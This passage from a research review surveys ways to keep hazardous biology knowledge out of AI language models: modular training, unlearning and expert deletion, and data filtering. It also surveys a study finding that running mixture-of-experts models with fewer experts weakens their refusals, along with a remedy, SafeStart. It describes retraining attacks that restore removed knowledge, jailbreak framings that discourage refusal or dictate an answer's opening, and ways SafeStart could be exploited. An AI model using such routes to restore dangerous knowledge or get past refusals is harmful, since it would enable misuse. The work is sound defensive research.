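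At 5 billion parameters, GRAM departed from the trend and did much better on virology, the subject it was meant to keep, apparently because of a change in the training program. A large batch does not fit on the processors at once, so the program adds up gradients from several smaller batches before it changes the weights. In the smaller GRAM models, this let gradients from general text mix into the modules' updates and weaken their specialisation. To compensate, Roland and colleagues trained those models on hazardous text three or four times as often. For the 5-billion-parameter model, they fixed the program but kept the extra hazardous text.

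A check on a model with 200 million parameters supports this explanation. Fixing the program raised the ratio on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed the ratio on removed subjects, from 0.70 to 0.69. But the researchers did not repeat the largest run with the right amount of hazardous text, and they trained the two largest sizes only once each. The results up to 2 billion parameters are therefore better evidence of a trend than the result at the largest size.

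### What a real product would need

Every GRAM result measures how well a model predicts text. Prediction error usually tracks practical ability, but a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know if it can help someone grow a virus, and these models are too small for a test of that ability to be very informative. Some hazardous knowledge may also be too closely connected to ordinary biology for any method to separate them. Shilov and colleagues add that an attacker may be able to supply missing information in the prompt, so they regard removal as one safeguard among several.

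GRAM has not been used in any of Anthropic's production models, and the company says it is "not sure it ever will be". AE Studio, which carried out the research with Anthropic, reports in its newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has named the research as a promising way to make models with downloadable weights safer. The developer of such a model would have to delete the hazardous modules before publishing it, because anyone who has the weights can switch a module back on.

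Nobody has yet post-trained a GRAM model. Roland and colleagues say post-training could either strengthen or erode the separation between core and modules. Morrison and colleagues found that post-training works poorly unless the shared weights can change, so a developer probably could not protect the separation just by freezing the core. If the training examples included questions about virology, the core might learn some of the answers. The developer would also have to choose which modules are on while the model learns to refuse, and check that it still refuses in the other 15 configurations.

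## Removing knowledge from a finished model and testing that it is gone

GRAM and selective masking control what each weight learns from the start of training, so they cannot be used on a finished model. The usual approach for a finished model is unlearning, further training meant to make the model worse at one subject while preserving its other abilities. Unlearned models often do badly on tests of hazardous knowledge but recover most of that knowledge after a little retraining. REX, a method from October 2026, instead concentrates the knowledge in added experts and then deletes them. Its effect is harder to reverse than that of unlearning, though part of it is still easy to undo.

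### Unlearning by changing the weights

The simplest method, gradient ascent, trains the model on hazardous text but moves each weight in the direction that increases the error. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried it on Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters. They tested the model on WMDP-Bio, which covers knowledge related to biological weapons, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. Both are multiple-choice tests on which guessing scores 25%. The WMDP-Bio score fell from 83.2% to 25.0%, but the MMLU score fell from 82.4% to 28.1%, so the model had also lost nearly all the general knowledge that MMLU tests.

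Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) is gentler. It picks one layer and trains the model to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{hazardous}}\lVert h(t) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{general}}\lVert h(t) - h_0(t)\rVert^2.$$

Here $h(t)$ is a token's vector in that layer, $h_0(t)$ is the same token's vector in the original model, and $u$ is a fixed random direction. The number $c$ sets the length of the target vector, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term pushes every token of hazardous text towards the same meaningless vector, which leaves little usable information for the later layers. The second term keeps the vectors for general text close to their original values.

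RMU lowered Qwen3.5's score on WMDP-Bio to 44.1 and left its MMLU score at 82.4. But Jin and colleagues let RMU change only three of the model's 40 layers, so any knowledge of viruses stored in the other 37 is still there.

### What comes back after retraining

If an unlearned model answers virology questions after being retrained on virology, it may have learned the answers again or never lost them. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a test that distinguishes these cases. They split a set of facts into two parts that shared as little information as possible, made the model unlearn both, retrained it on the larger part (80%) and tested it on the rest. If the model can then answer questions about facts that were not in the retraining data, it probably never lost them.

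The table gives accuracy on the held-out questions for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The original model scored 57.6 on cybersecurity and 64.0 on biology.

| Unlearning method | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Retrained | Biology, unlearned | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

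On cybersecurity, RMU lost about 90% of its effect. Xiao and colleagues trace this to the directions in which the model's internal vectors vary. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation and are common to nearly all the hazardous texts. Unlearning mostly changes the vectors along these directions, and retraining on almost any text from the subject changes them back. In their simplified analysis, the share of the change along direction $k$ that $T$ steps of retraining reverse is roughly

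$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. If the exponent is 5 for a dominant direction, retraining reverses 99% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the exponent is 0.05 and retraining reverses only 5%.

The last two rows of the table come from methods that use this idea. MLP Breaking makes the outputs of feed-forward networks on hazardous text point away from their original directions. CIR removes the dominant directions from the weight updates, and MCU removes them from the vectors used to compute the training penalty. With both, the biology score recovered by less than four points, and MMLU stayed within a point of the original 65.1. Unlearning after training therefore shows some promise, although these tests used only a modest amount of retraining.

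*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that unlearning disables a shared route to many facts rather than erasing each one, and that retraining on a few examples reopens the route. The study also measured how accessible the knowledge was in each unlearned model before retraining. The more accessible it was, the fewer retraining steps the model needed to recover it, with a correlation of −0.70. A developer could use this measurement to reject weak candidates early, but would still need to test the others by retraining them.

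*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared RMU with data filtering on medical text and found that RMU's resistance to retraining fell faster as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, an RMU model recovered with fewer retraining tokens than either kind of filtered model. A model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many, and a model trained on text with individual medical words removed needed 13 times as many.

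### REX copies the knowledge into experts and deletes them

REX, the method of Jin and colleagues, applies the training rule of selective masking to a finished MoE model. It has four steps:

1. In each layer, count how often the router picks each expert on hazardous text and on general text. Copy the eight experts with the largest difference, and scale down the originals by a factor of 0.3 to 0.7.
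2. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can update only the copies, and general text can update only the original experts and runs with the copies masked. Extra penalties teach the router to send hazardous text to the copies and general text elsewhere. Attention and the shared experts stay frozen.
3. Delete the copies, then apply RMU to the remaining experts in a few early layers.
4. Put the copies back, finetune the whole model to follow instructions, and delete them again before publishing. Vetted users can have the version that keeps them.

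Step 1 uses the difference because some experts are busy on every kind of text, and copying those would capture nothing specific to biology.

Much of what Jin and colleagues call relocating knowledge is copying. In four of their six experiments, including Qwen3.5 on biology, they set the copies' learning rate to zero in step 2, so training changed only the router and the original experts. The copies held hazardous knowledge because the originals had held it. REX therefore depends on how much the originals forget.

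These are the results on biology before finetuning.

| Model | WMDP-Bio, original | RMU | REX | MMLU, original | RMU | REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 44.1 | 32.4 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 77.2 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 37.4 | 29.6 | 85.0 | 84.3 | 81.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 29.2 | 33.6 | 74.3 | 70.0 | 68.7 |

REX removed more of the targeted knowledge than RMU on Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, but less on Gemma 4. It also removed more general knowledge on all three models. In cybersecurity, RMU did slightly better on Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, and REX did much better on Intern-S2. Based on these scores alone, a developer would have little reason to prefer REX, the more complicated method.

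The copies hold the biology knowledge. Putting them back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its biology score from 32.4 to 80.8, so one model can serve both vetted users and the public. On Intern-S2, deleting the copies lowered the score from 79.4 to 64.3, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen experts lowered it only to 78.9.

REX's advantage appears after finetuning. Jin and colleagues finetuned every model on the same 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data that excluded the life sciences. The data contained little or nothing that could teach a model virology, so a large rise in the WMDP-Bio score means that the knowledge was already in the model.

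| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU alone, then finetuned | 78.3 | 82.0 | 60.8 |
| Copies deleted, no RMU | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| The same model, finetuned without the copies | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Finetuned with the copies, then deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

RMU alone lost most of its effect. REX did much better when the copies were in place during finetuning, probably because the router sent biology-related tokens to the copies, so removing the copies also removed the resulting changes.

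However, only the developer has the copies. When Jin and colleagues finetuned the reduced model without them, the scores of Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 returned almost exactly to their levels before RMU, so only deleting the experts had a lasting effect. The original weights of Qwen3.5 still held enough knowledge for a score of about 63. A company that downloaded the reduced base model and finetuned it on its own harmless data could unintentionally restore that knowledge.

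Jin and colleagues did not finetune the final public version further or retrain any model on hazardous text, so REX has passed a much easier test than the one applied to data filtering.

### How well data filtering resists retraining

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) set the usual standard of comparison. It trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version, used in the last phase of training, sent these documents to a small classifier and restored those it judged harmless. The filtered models showed no loss of ability outside biology.

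They then retrained the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subject, over about 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the best safeguards added after training. Finetuning on Wikipedia text did not change their scores on hazardous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. That method scrambles a model's internal vectors on hazardous text, much as RMU does.

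The retraining took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power, because building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000.

Filtering also does not guarantee slow relearning, even if a filtered model relearns slowly in one test. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found that the difference in recovery between these filtered and unfiltered models can vanish or reverse when the retraining conditions change.

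The result also depends on what counts as recovery. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data of a model with 1 billion parameters. After further training on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Both models had originally trained on educational web pages, so some of this quick gain probably came from adapting to the style of research papers. Token counts from different tests are therefore hard to compare, and the ratio of a model's count to a filtered model's count in the same test is more informative.

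Suppressing knowledge repeatedly during pretraining can make it harder to relearn than filtering alone does. Glarou and Jaggi also trained a model that took one step of gradient ascent on the removed medical documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. It needed 2.09 million tokens to recover, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and its error on general text was almost the same. Applying RMU to the filtered model after training raised the number only to 150,000. However, repeated suppression has to happen during pretraining, so it cannot be used on a finished model.

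### Knowledge from prompts, search and reasoning

A model can use a fact it never learned if the user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats that were hard to answer without a particular research abstract and easy with it. The filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no model resisted retraining combined with a supplied abstract.

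They reply that if a search tool can find the passage, the user could have found it too, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing for a single fact in one abstract. It is weaker for a task that requires finding a hundred papers, noticing which ones disagree and combining the rest, because an AI agent could save an untrained person most of that work.

A reader of Roland and colleagues' forum post on GRAM objected more broadly that it is unclear what removing a module would achieve if future models keep learning after release or work out missing knowledge for themselves. The reply was that data filtering faces the same problem and is still useful. A model that has to read millions of tokens of virology before it can help costs more to misuse than one that already knows the subject. The company running it can also watch for that material in the prompt and step in before the model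 gives dangerous instructions.

Both points hold for a model that runs on the company's own servers. When users download the weights, nobody monitors their prompts, so the only remaining obstacle is the extra effort. That effort will shrink as models get better at reading and reasoning. Removal will probably last longest for practical details that people learn in a laboratory and seldom write down, because a model can't look them up or easily deduce them.

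For a hosted model, the ability to use supplied knowledge can even be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train one filtered model and give trusted users access to a database of sensitive documents. This would provide some of the access control that GRAM aims for without any modules. However, a model that relies on documents in its prompt may be less capable than an expert model trained on the field.

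### When hazardous and useful knowledge overlap

General biology overlaps with dangerous virology, a more basic difficulty that Roland and colleagues list among their open questions. If the two cannot be separated, filtering also fails, because any filter strict enough to work would remove too much useful biology.

REX shows how much the overlap can lower scores. On Qwen3.5, the MMLU score for ten biology and health subjects fell from 86.9 to 66.9, while the score for all other subjects fell from 81.7 to 79.0. The overall score fell by only about five points because those ten subjects make up 15% of the questions, but a medical student would mostly use the model for the subjects that fell by 20.

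*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) recommends testing neighbouring subjects separately for this reason. In its test of RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose about 10,000-fold on the hazardous text and about 100-fold on harmless text from the same fields. Perplexity on Wikipedia text did not change, so an evaluation that used only general text would have found no damage.

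Glarou and Jaggi's results are more encouraging. At 1 billion parameters, their suppression method raised the model's error on medical questions about seven times as much as on biology questions, compared with about three times for filtering alone. Medicine and biology overlap a lot, so it seems possible to separate subjects fairly cleanly at this level of detail. None of these experiments tried the harder task of removing only the virology that a weapon maker needs while keeping what a vaccine researcher uses.

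Access control reduces the harm from removing too much knowledge, because a vetted vaccine researcher can still use the full version. Students, family doctors and small laboratories without a vetting process would get the weaker model, so the developer still has to decide how much of their loss is acceptable.

Removal also works better for some targets than others. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering toxic text has sometimes made models less robust to harmful prompts. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

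### A procedure for testing removal

A developer can combine these experiments into a test with five steps:

1. **Choose the reference models.** One is the full model. The other is a model of the same size and design that trained on filtered data.
2. **Measure before retraining.** Test the removed subject, its neighbours and general ability separately, in every configuration that users will get.
3. **Finetune on harmless data.** Use a few hundred million tokens that do not mention the removed subject, as Jin and colleagues did.
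4. **Retrain on the removed subject.** Start at half a million tokens and continue to at least 300 million, keeping some facts back for the test. Try several learning rates and report the one that brings the knowledge back fastest.
5. **Supply the knowledge in the prompt.** Report this result separately, because a filtered model is likely to fail here too.

For most finished models, nobody has trained a second version on filtered data, and doing so would cost as much as training the original. The developer can instead train two small models, one on filtered data and one on all the data, then apply the removal method to the second and compare it with the first. The comparison is weaker evidence about the full-size model, because RMU's resistance to retraining falls as models get larger.

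The reference model should also match the reduced one in general ability, because a badly damaged model may relearn slowly for that reason alone. To check for this, Shilov and colleagues repeated their retraining test with earlier versions of the filtered models, which predicted general text only as well as the masked model, and found that the masked model still resisted relearning.

Step 2 needs questions whose answers a model cannot guess. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. REX's score of 42.8% after finetuning is below that, so it may reflect little real knowledge. Comparing scores with the usual 25% baseline can therefore make removal look less complete than it is. To reduce guessing, O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a second version, they scored each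 possible answer separately, so that the model could not compare them. A developer with a capable model should add tasks with written answers, which are closer to what a malicious user would ask for.

The token budget in step 4 should be a range because the right number depends on the attacker. *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens over two passes through the data, so it used roughly 300 times as much distinct text as Roland and colleagues, who used half a million tokens. A curve of the score against the number of tokens is more useful than a result at one budget.

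To summarise steps 3 and 4, the developer can compute the share of the lost score that returns:

$$\rho = \frac{s_{\text{retrained}} - s_{\text{reduced}}}{s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{reduced}}}.$$

After harmless finetuning, $\rho$ for biology on Qwen3.5 was 0.87 with RMU. With REX, it was 0.60 without the copies and 0.20 with them in place.

Any of the following should count as failure:

- The score on the removed subject rises clearly after harmless finetuning, and the filtered model's score does not.
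- The reduced model reaches the full model's score with fewer hazardous tokens than the filtered model needs, or recovers more of the held-out facts from the same number.
- Neighbouring subjects lose more than a limit that the developer set before the test.

REX's reduced Qwen3.5 would almost certainly fail on the first count, since harmless data raised its score from 32.4 to 63.0. MCU with CIR passed a version of the held-out test, but that test used a small budget and had no filtered model for comparison.

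A model that passes is about as safe as one trained on filtered data, which may not be safe enough if the model is large. Before releasing the weights, the developer therefore also needs to set an absolute limit on what the model can help someone do, and check that the model stays within it both before and after the retraining.

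## Whether a model run with fewer experts still refuses harmful requests

Removing knowledge protects against misuse only in the subjects a developer has chosen to remove. On other subjects, the model still has to refuse harmful requests, and an operator who runs it with fewer experts to save time may weaken those refusals without noticing. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues seem to have run the most direct test of this. When the prompt discouraged refusal, reducing the number of experts to a commonly recommended setting made three of nine models clearly more likely to answer harmful requests, while their scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

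The test assumes an operator who has checked only how expert reduction affects accuracy. The operator can turn it on with one line of configuration in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The user can't see or change this setting and only sends harmful requests.

### Nine models and 472 requests

The models have between 7 and 57 billion parameters and normally run four, six or eight experts per token. The main test kept two thirds of those experts, rounded up, which meant three of four, four of six or six of eight. Chen and colleagues had recommended about this level as a starting point because it reduces accuracy so little.

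The 472 harmful requests come from two public collections, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Each model got every request in three framings: on its own, inside a prompt that discourages refusal, and inside a prompt that dictates how the answer begins. An automated judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled each answer safe or harmful, and a second judge served as a check. Two people also labelled 587 of the answers without knowing which configuration had produced them, and agreed on 97.3%.

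The table covers the seven models in the main comparison. Changes are in percentage points, and a plus sign means the model answered more harmful requests with fewer experts.

| Model | Experts kept | Full model, refusal discouraged | Change, refusal discouraged | Change, opening dictated | Change, plain request | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 of 4 | 46.6% | +18.4 | +6.8 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
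| OLMoE | 6 of 8 | 24.2% | +9.5 | +5.3 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4 of 6 | 43.6% | +6.6 | −2.3 | +3.4 | −1.8 |
| Ling-lite | 4 of 6 | 41.7% | +0.8 | +6.8 | +0.8 | −1.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 of 4 | 6.6% | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.6 | not tested |
| Qwen3-30B | 6 of 8 | 10.0% | −4.2 | −3.6 | 0.0 | −1.8 |
| Moonlight | 4 of 6 | 86.9% | −5.3 | −0.6 | −4.9 | −0.8 |

After correction for multiple tests, six of the 21 changes in harmful compliance are statistically significant increases and four are significant decreases. The models differ too much for an average to be useful, so operators have to test their own. The results also depend on how requests are framed. An operator who tested Qwen1.5-MoE only on plain requests would have found no net change.

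The usual checks would not have revealed the weaker refusal. MMLU scores fell by less than two points in every case, and Qwen1.5-MoE refused 18.8% of harmless requests, down from 24.0%, which an operator might mistake for an improvement. Lower accuracy alone does not explain the weaker refusal. Storing Qwen1.5-MoE in 4 bits per weight reduced its accuracy more than expert reduction did, but its harmful compliance fell by 8.5 points.

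### Comparing the answers request by request

Both versions of a model get the same requests, so each request has a pair of labels, one for each version. These are the pairs of labels for Qwen1.5-MoE when the prompt discourages refusal.

| | Harmful with fewer experts | Safe with fewer experts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful with all experts | 206 | 14 |
| Safe with all experts | 101 | 151 |

The full model gave harmful answers to 220 of the 472 requests. With fewer experts, the total rose to 307, an increase of 18.4 percentage points. Of the 252 requests that the full model handled safely, 101 (40%) received harmful answers with fewer experts, while 14 answers changed from harmful to safe.

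Only the 115 answers that changed can show whether expert reduction pushes in one direction. If it didn't, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 101 to 14 would be

$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{14}\binom{115}{i}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{115} \approx 2 \times 10^{-17}.$$

Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same request, because small rounding differences on the GPU can make it choose a different word, which then affects the rest of the answer. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reran the full Qwen1.5-MoE with the requests in a different order, 9 answers turned harmful and 11 turned safe. A fair coin tossed 20 times would give a split at least that uneven 82% of the time. Across 84 such comparisons on the seven models, the net change never exceeded 2.75 points, so a difference of one or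 two points is probably noise.

Counting pairs also reveals changes that cancel out. When Qwen1.5-MoE ran with fewer experts, 14 of its answers to plain requests turned harmful and 14 turned safe, compared with 4 and 5 in a rerun. Expert reduction therefore changed the model's behaviour here too, without changing the total number of harmful answers.

Human annotators found a somewhat smaller increase than the automated judge did. On Qwen1.5-MoE, they found a rise of 13.6 points in clearly harmful answers, or 17.0 points when they included answers that complied but were too vague to use. The judge found 18.4. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they found a rise of only 2.5 points, which could be chance, or 4.7 with the vague answers included. The result for Qwen1.5-MoE is therefore solid, but much of the increase for DeepSeek-V2-Lite consists of answers too vague to be of much help. Nobody labelled OLMoE's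 answers by hand, but the second automated judge found a rise of 8.3 points, similar to the first judge's 9.5.

### Deeper cuts and other ways of saving experts

With about half the experts, the increases grew to 22.2 points on Qwen1.5-MoE, 13.4 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 36.0 on OLMoE. Two further models, which Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues added after settling the main comparison, kept refusing harmful requests with two thirds of their experts but did so less often with fewer. The increase was 13.8 points on DeepSeek-MoE-16B with three of six experts, and 4.2 on Qwen2-57B with five of eight.

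The judge's scores can be misleading when a model runs with very few of its experts. With two of its eight experts, Qwen3-30B appeared to become 24.8 points more compliant. But it could hardly solve school mathematics problems any more, nearly half of its newly "harmful" answers were mostly repetition, and the second judge recorded a 4.7-point fall in compliance.

Some methods vary the number of experts from token to token. Top-p routing adds experts until their combined weight reaches a threshold. It raised harmful compliance by 30.1 points on Qwen1.5-MoE, 11.2 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 8.9 on OLMoE, and it reduced mathematics performance more than plain expert reduction did. Another method, which skips experts whose weight is small compared with the top expert's, caused no significant increase in harmful compliance at a similar average number of experts.

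Removing more experts does not always increase compliance with harmful requests. LExI gives each layer its own fixed number of experts. In a reimplementation on Qwen1.5-MoE, cutting the total across layers by a sixth raised harmful compliance by 16.1 points, while cutting it by half raised compliance by only 2.2 points, which could be chance. An operator therefore can't assume that a smaller cut is safe because a larger one passed testing.

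### The weight lost with the dropped experts

Five of the nine models do not rescale the chosen experts' weights to sum to one, so dropping an expert also lowers the total weight. All five became significantly more compliant at some level of reduction when the prompt discouraged refusal. Of the four that rescale, only Qwen3-30B became significantly more compliant, and only at the setting where it had stopped working.

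Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues changed one thing at a time to separate the two effects of dropping an expert. The table shows the change in compliance with harmful requests when the prompt discourages refusal.

| What changes | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer experts, less total weight | +18.4 | +6.6 | +9.5 |
| All experts, but less total weight | +4.0 | +8.1 | +4.2 |
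| Fewer experts, total weight restored | +12.3 | −2.1 | +0.6 |
| Lowest-ranked chosen expert replaced by the next in line | +11.9 | +6.1 | +5.3 |

Reducing the experts' total weight was enough to weaken refusal in all three models. Removing experts without reducing the total weight weakened refusal only in Qwen1.5-MoE, though in OLMoE the two changes together had about twice the sum of their separate effects. Results from Ling-lite support the same explanation. Ling-lite normally rescales the remaining experts' weights, and its compliance with harmful requests hardly changed when it used four experts instead of six, but compliance rose by 5.7 points when the researchers switched the rescaling off.

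Rescaling is thus a useful warning sign rather than a guarantee, since Ling-lite did get worse when the prompt dictated the opening.

### Why the start of a response decides

A refusal usually shows in the first few words. In one test request, the user wants to post fake bad reviews of a rival bar. The full and reduced versions of Qwen1.5-MoE begin their answers with the same token but differ at the second, and the full version then refuses while the reduced one gives instructions. Of the 101 answers that turned harmful, 92 differed from the full model's answer at the first token.

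That is only a correlation, so the researchers also changed the number of experts partway through a response. When Qwen1.5-MoE used fewer experts for the prompt and the first token, then all of them for the rest, compliance with harmful requests rose by 16.7 points, or 91% of the full effect. The share was 62% on OLMoE and about half on DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

The reverse experiment keeps the usual number of experts for part of the process and reduces it for the rest. The last token of the prompt is a special case because processing it produces the first token of the answer.

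| Where all experts run | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | +18.4 | +6.6 | +9.5 |
| The prompt except its last token | +9.1 | +2.8 | −0.6 |
| The last prompt token and the start of the answer | +7.0 | +2.3 | +8.9 |
| The whole prompt | +0.4 | +0.8 | 0.0 |
| The whole prompt and the start of the answer | −0.6 | +0.6 | +1.3 |

In OLMoE, nearly all the damage happens while the model reads the prompt tokens before the last one. Later tokens draw on these through attention, so errors in them carry over into the answer. In Qwen1.5-MoE, both the earlier tokens and the last one contribute to the damage.

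The threshold method fits this pattern. At the last prompt token, it kept more experts than plain reduction did (an average of 7.2 instead of 6 on OLMoE), while top-p routing kept fewer than plain reduction on Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the two models where top-p routing did the most harm.

Inside the model, expert reduction makes a harmful request look slightly more like a harmless one. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues averaged the vectors at the last prompt token over 256 harmful requests and over 256 harmless ones. The difference between the averages gives a direction $u$, scaled to length one. Reduction shifted harmful requests along it towards the harmless side, by 17% of the distance between the averages on Qwen1.5-MoE and 12% on OLMoE. They then corrected only that shift, replacing the reduced model's vector $h$ with

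$$h' = h + \bigl((h_{\text{full}} - h)\cdot u\bigr)\,u,$$

where $h_{\text{full}}$ is the full model's vector. This removed 97% of the increase caused by the first token on Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% on OLMoE, although the OLMoE figure is very uncertain. Corrections along random directions did nothing useful. Applying the same shift to the full model reproduced all of that increase on Qwen1.5-MoE and three quarters of it on OLMoE.

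Almost every refusal shifted toward compliance, but those that became harmful responses were mostly the ones the model had been least confident in. On Qwen1.5-MoE, 70% of the least confident third of refusals became harmful, compared with 13% of the most confident third. This may also explain why plain requests were mostly unaffected, since the models started out strongly inclined to refuse them.

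DeepSeek-MoE-16B is an exception. It became much more compliant when run with half its experts, but less compliant when the reduced model generated only the first token and the full model generated the rest of the answer. Something other than the first token must explain the increase in compliance, and the experiments do not identify it.

For most models, this mechanism allows a quick check that needs no generated answers. The operator runs each prompt once through both versions and measures the probability $P$ that the answer opens with a refusal. Across six models, the change in harmful compliance was roughly

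$$\Delta \approx -15.2 \times \Delta \ln P$$

percentage points, for plain requests and for prompts that discourage refusal. On OLMoE with six experts, the average of $\ln P$ fell by 0.58, which predicts a rise of 8.8 points, and the measured rise was 9.5. The check gets DeepSeek-MoE-16B wrong, and a full test on one GPU takes only minutes, so it makes sense mainly for narrowing down a long list of settings.

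### Running all the experts at the start

The remedy, SafeStart, runs all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, then switches to the reduced number. With SafeStart, when the prompt discouraged refusal, harmful compliance stayed within 1.3 points of the full model's rate on all three affected models. With half the experts, it rose by at most 0.6 points, compared with 13 to 36 points without SafeStart.

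The researchers had developed the method on those 472 requests, so they tested it on 889 new ones without changing any settings. They followed an analysis plan written before they generated any answers.

| Model | Fewer experts throughout | With SafeStart |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | +21.4 | +0.6 |
| OLMoE | +10.3 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +5.8 | +2.6 |

SafeStart passed the planned test on Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE. The test allowed a rise of at most three points after accounting for uncertainty. SafeStart failed on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where it removed only 56% of the increase. Protecting eight tokens removed 90% of the overall increase on these requests, compared with 81% for protecting one token.

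SafeStart also worked with other methods of running fewer experts. With LExI, OLMoE's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 15.6% to 46.4%, and SafeStart lowered it to 18.5%.

### What the speed gain amounts to

As with expert subsets, the time saved depends on how many requests the GPU handles together. The table shows what percentage faster each model generated text than it did with all its experts. The number before the slash is for expert reduction alone, and the number after it is for SafeStart.

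| Requests at once | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 / 5.7 | 3.0 / 2.3 | 14.4 / 11.9 |
| 8 | 15.8 / 15.9 | 27.4 / 23.4 | 16.0 / 15.0 |
| 32 | 8.2 / 8.3 | 11.4 / 11.9 | 11.1 / 9.8 |
| 128 | 0.9 / 1.2 | 2.2 / 1.8 | 4.0 / 3.2 |

The gain peaks at around eight requests because the share of GPU time saved is roughly the share of expert fetches avoided times the share of time the experts take up. With one request, Qwen1.5-MoE avoids a quarter of its fetches, but the experts take up only a third of the time, so it saves about 8%. With eight requests, it fetches 17.8 different experts per layer instead of 22.1, about 19% fewer, but the experts take up 63% of the time, so it saves about 12%. With 128 requests, the batch needs nearly all 60 experts either way, and the saving drops below 1%. Measured savings were close to these estimates.

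Running fewer experts would thus weaken refusals with almost no benefit to a busy provider. Such a provider should leave expert reduction off, which the SafeStart software can do automatically above a chosen batch size.

At small batch sizes, SafeStart lets an operator switch off more experts. With about half the experts and eight requests at once, it was 38% to 44% faster than the full model. It was also much faster than simply reducing the experts to two thirds, and it affected refusals far less. However, its scores on school mathematics problems were still three to five points below the full model's.

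The first word appears no sooner, because the model processes the whole prompt without reducing the number of experts. Operators whose users send long documents and want one-line answers will gain little. On a live server with requests arriving at random, SafeStart on Qwen1.5-MoE kept 60% to 65% of the gain from using fewer experts at up to four requests per second, partly because the reduced model writes shorter answers and so clears its queue sooner.

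### Where SafeStart fails

SafeStart protects the opening of an answer, so it can fail when the decision to comply comes later. If the prompt dictates the opening words, those words may fill all eight protected tokens. On Ling-lite, such prompts raised harmful compliance by 12.5 points with SafeStart, compared with 6.8 for reduction alone. Protecting 32 tokens cut the rise to 1.5 points but slowed generation somewhat. On Qwen1.5-MoE, hiding the harmful request among unrelated tasks raised harmful compliance by 5.1 points with SafeStart and did not raise it without SafeStart.

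These are old, public tricks that nobody designed for use against SafeStart. An attacker who knew that the model has fewer experts from the ninth token on could write prompts to exploit that. The researchers did not test such attacks.

SafeStart is harder to apply to conversations, where servers normally store the attention data for earlier turns and reuse it. The model wrote most of its earlier answers with fewer experts, so the stored data for those answers doesn't match what the full model would have computed. The current software handles only single requests, and a version for conversations would have to track which experts produced the stored data.

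SafeStart is also designed only to restore the full model's behaviour, which may itself be unsafe. When the prompt discouraged refusal, Moonlight answered 87% of the harmful requests even with all its experts running. If running fewer experts makes a model safer, SafeStart loses that benefit.

### Permanent pruning and merging

An operator can't apply SafeStart to a pruned model, because the removed experts no longer exist. The pruned model therefore has to refuse harmful requests without them, and there is much less evidence on whether it does.

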